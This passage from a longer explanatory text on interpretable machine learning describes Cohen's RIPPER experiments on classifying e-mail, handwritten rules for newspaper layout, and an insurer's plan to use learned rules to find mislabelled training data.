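RIPPER's creator also tested it on real mail. Cohen (1996), in *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, wanted rules that people could understand and change, because their interests and their mail change over time. He gives an example of rules for recognising a call for papers, an invitation to submit research to a conference:

```
call-for-papers <- subject contains "cfp" and "95"
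call-for-papers <- subject contains "cfp" and "1995"
call-for-papers <- body contains "call" and "papers"
```

A reader can see that the first two rules will stop working when the year changes, and can replace "95" with "96". It would be harder to tell what to update in a model that gives a weight to every word.

Cohen compared RIPPER with a standard method of this second kind, which weights words by how often they occur in a message and how rare they are elsewhere. The first test was to pick out talk announcements from four years of messages on an electronic bulletin board at work. In 175 comparisons using training sets of different sizes, RIPPER was significantly more accurate in 70 and significantly less accurate in 3. The second test used three collections of his own mail, which he had sorted into folders by hand. The two methods did about equally well, and on the largest collection they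 agreed on nearly 98 per cent of messages. For this kind of mail, readable rules were therefore little or no less accurate than word weights.

The third test used mail from colleagues who ran Ishmail, a program that sorts messages by rules its users write. Some had created mailboxes with rules that were only roughly right or did nothing, and then moved messages into them by hand. Cohen realised that these users had unintentionally produced training data. He collected eleven such categories from three people, and RIPPER had a lower error rate than the word-weighting method on eight. For one user's talk announcements, RIPPER's error rate was 8 per cent and the word-weighting method's was 20 per cent.

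All three users were computer scientists who had written mail rules before, so these were probably categories for which good rules are hard to write by hand, which makes RIPPER's success more impressive. But the study measured only RIPPER's accuracy and speed. None of the users edited a learned rule, so the study did not test the main advantage Cohen hoped for. The students who later read RIPPER's rules for Enron's mail did not edit them either.

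### Rules that people write themselves

A person who knows the subject can sometimes write better rules than RIPPER learns. In *Processing the Structure of Documents*, Gutehrlé and Atanassova (2022) labelled each part of scanned pages from French newspapers and magazines from 1900 to 1945, for example as a title, a header or ordinary text. The rules they wrote by hand after studying the training documents did better than both RIPPER and boosted trees in nearly every test, mainly because the handwritten rules found more of the items of each kind.

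The comparison somewhat favoured the handwritten rules, which could use attributes that the other methods did not have, such as the typical height of a line in the whole document. The test set also contained only six documents. But the result is worth considering alongside the successes, since a learned rule set is only one way to get a readable classifier. Gutehrlé and Atanassova still see a use for rule learners, because newspaper layouts change quickly and a program could produce a first set of rules for each period.

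### What the insurer wants rules for

Allianz Private Krankenversicherung is the insurer behind the dental-bill study. Besides giving reasons for classifications, Nössig and colleagues want to use accurate rules to find inconsistencies in the training data systematically and discuss them with experts to improve the data.

Suppose a learned rule assigns any bill line containing certain words to "material costs", and 97 of the 100 lines it covers have that label. The other three may be real exceptions, or a clerk may have labelled them wrongly. An expert can check the three lines against the rule and decide. If the labels are wrong, correcting them improves the data for every model trained on it later, including the black box.

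For this purpose, the rule only has to be specific enough for an expert to disagree with. It does not have to describe a cause or even determine the final classification. A black box could also flag lines whose labels look wrong, but the expert would have to work out what was unusual about each one. The rule shows the words that the three lines share with the other 97.
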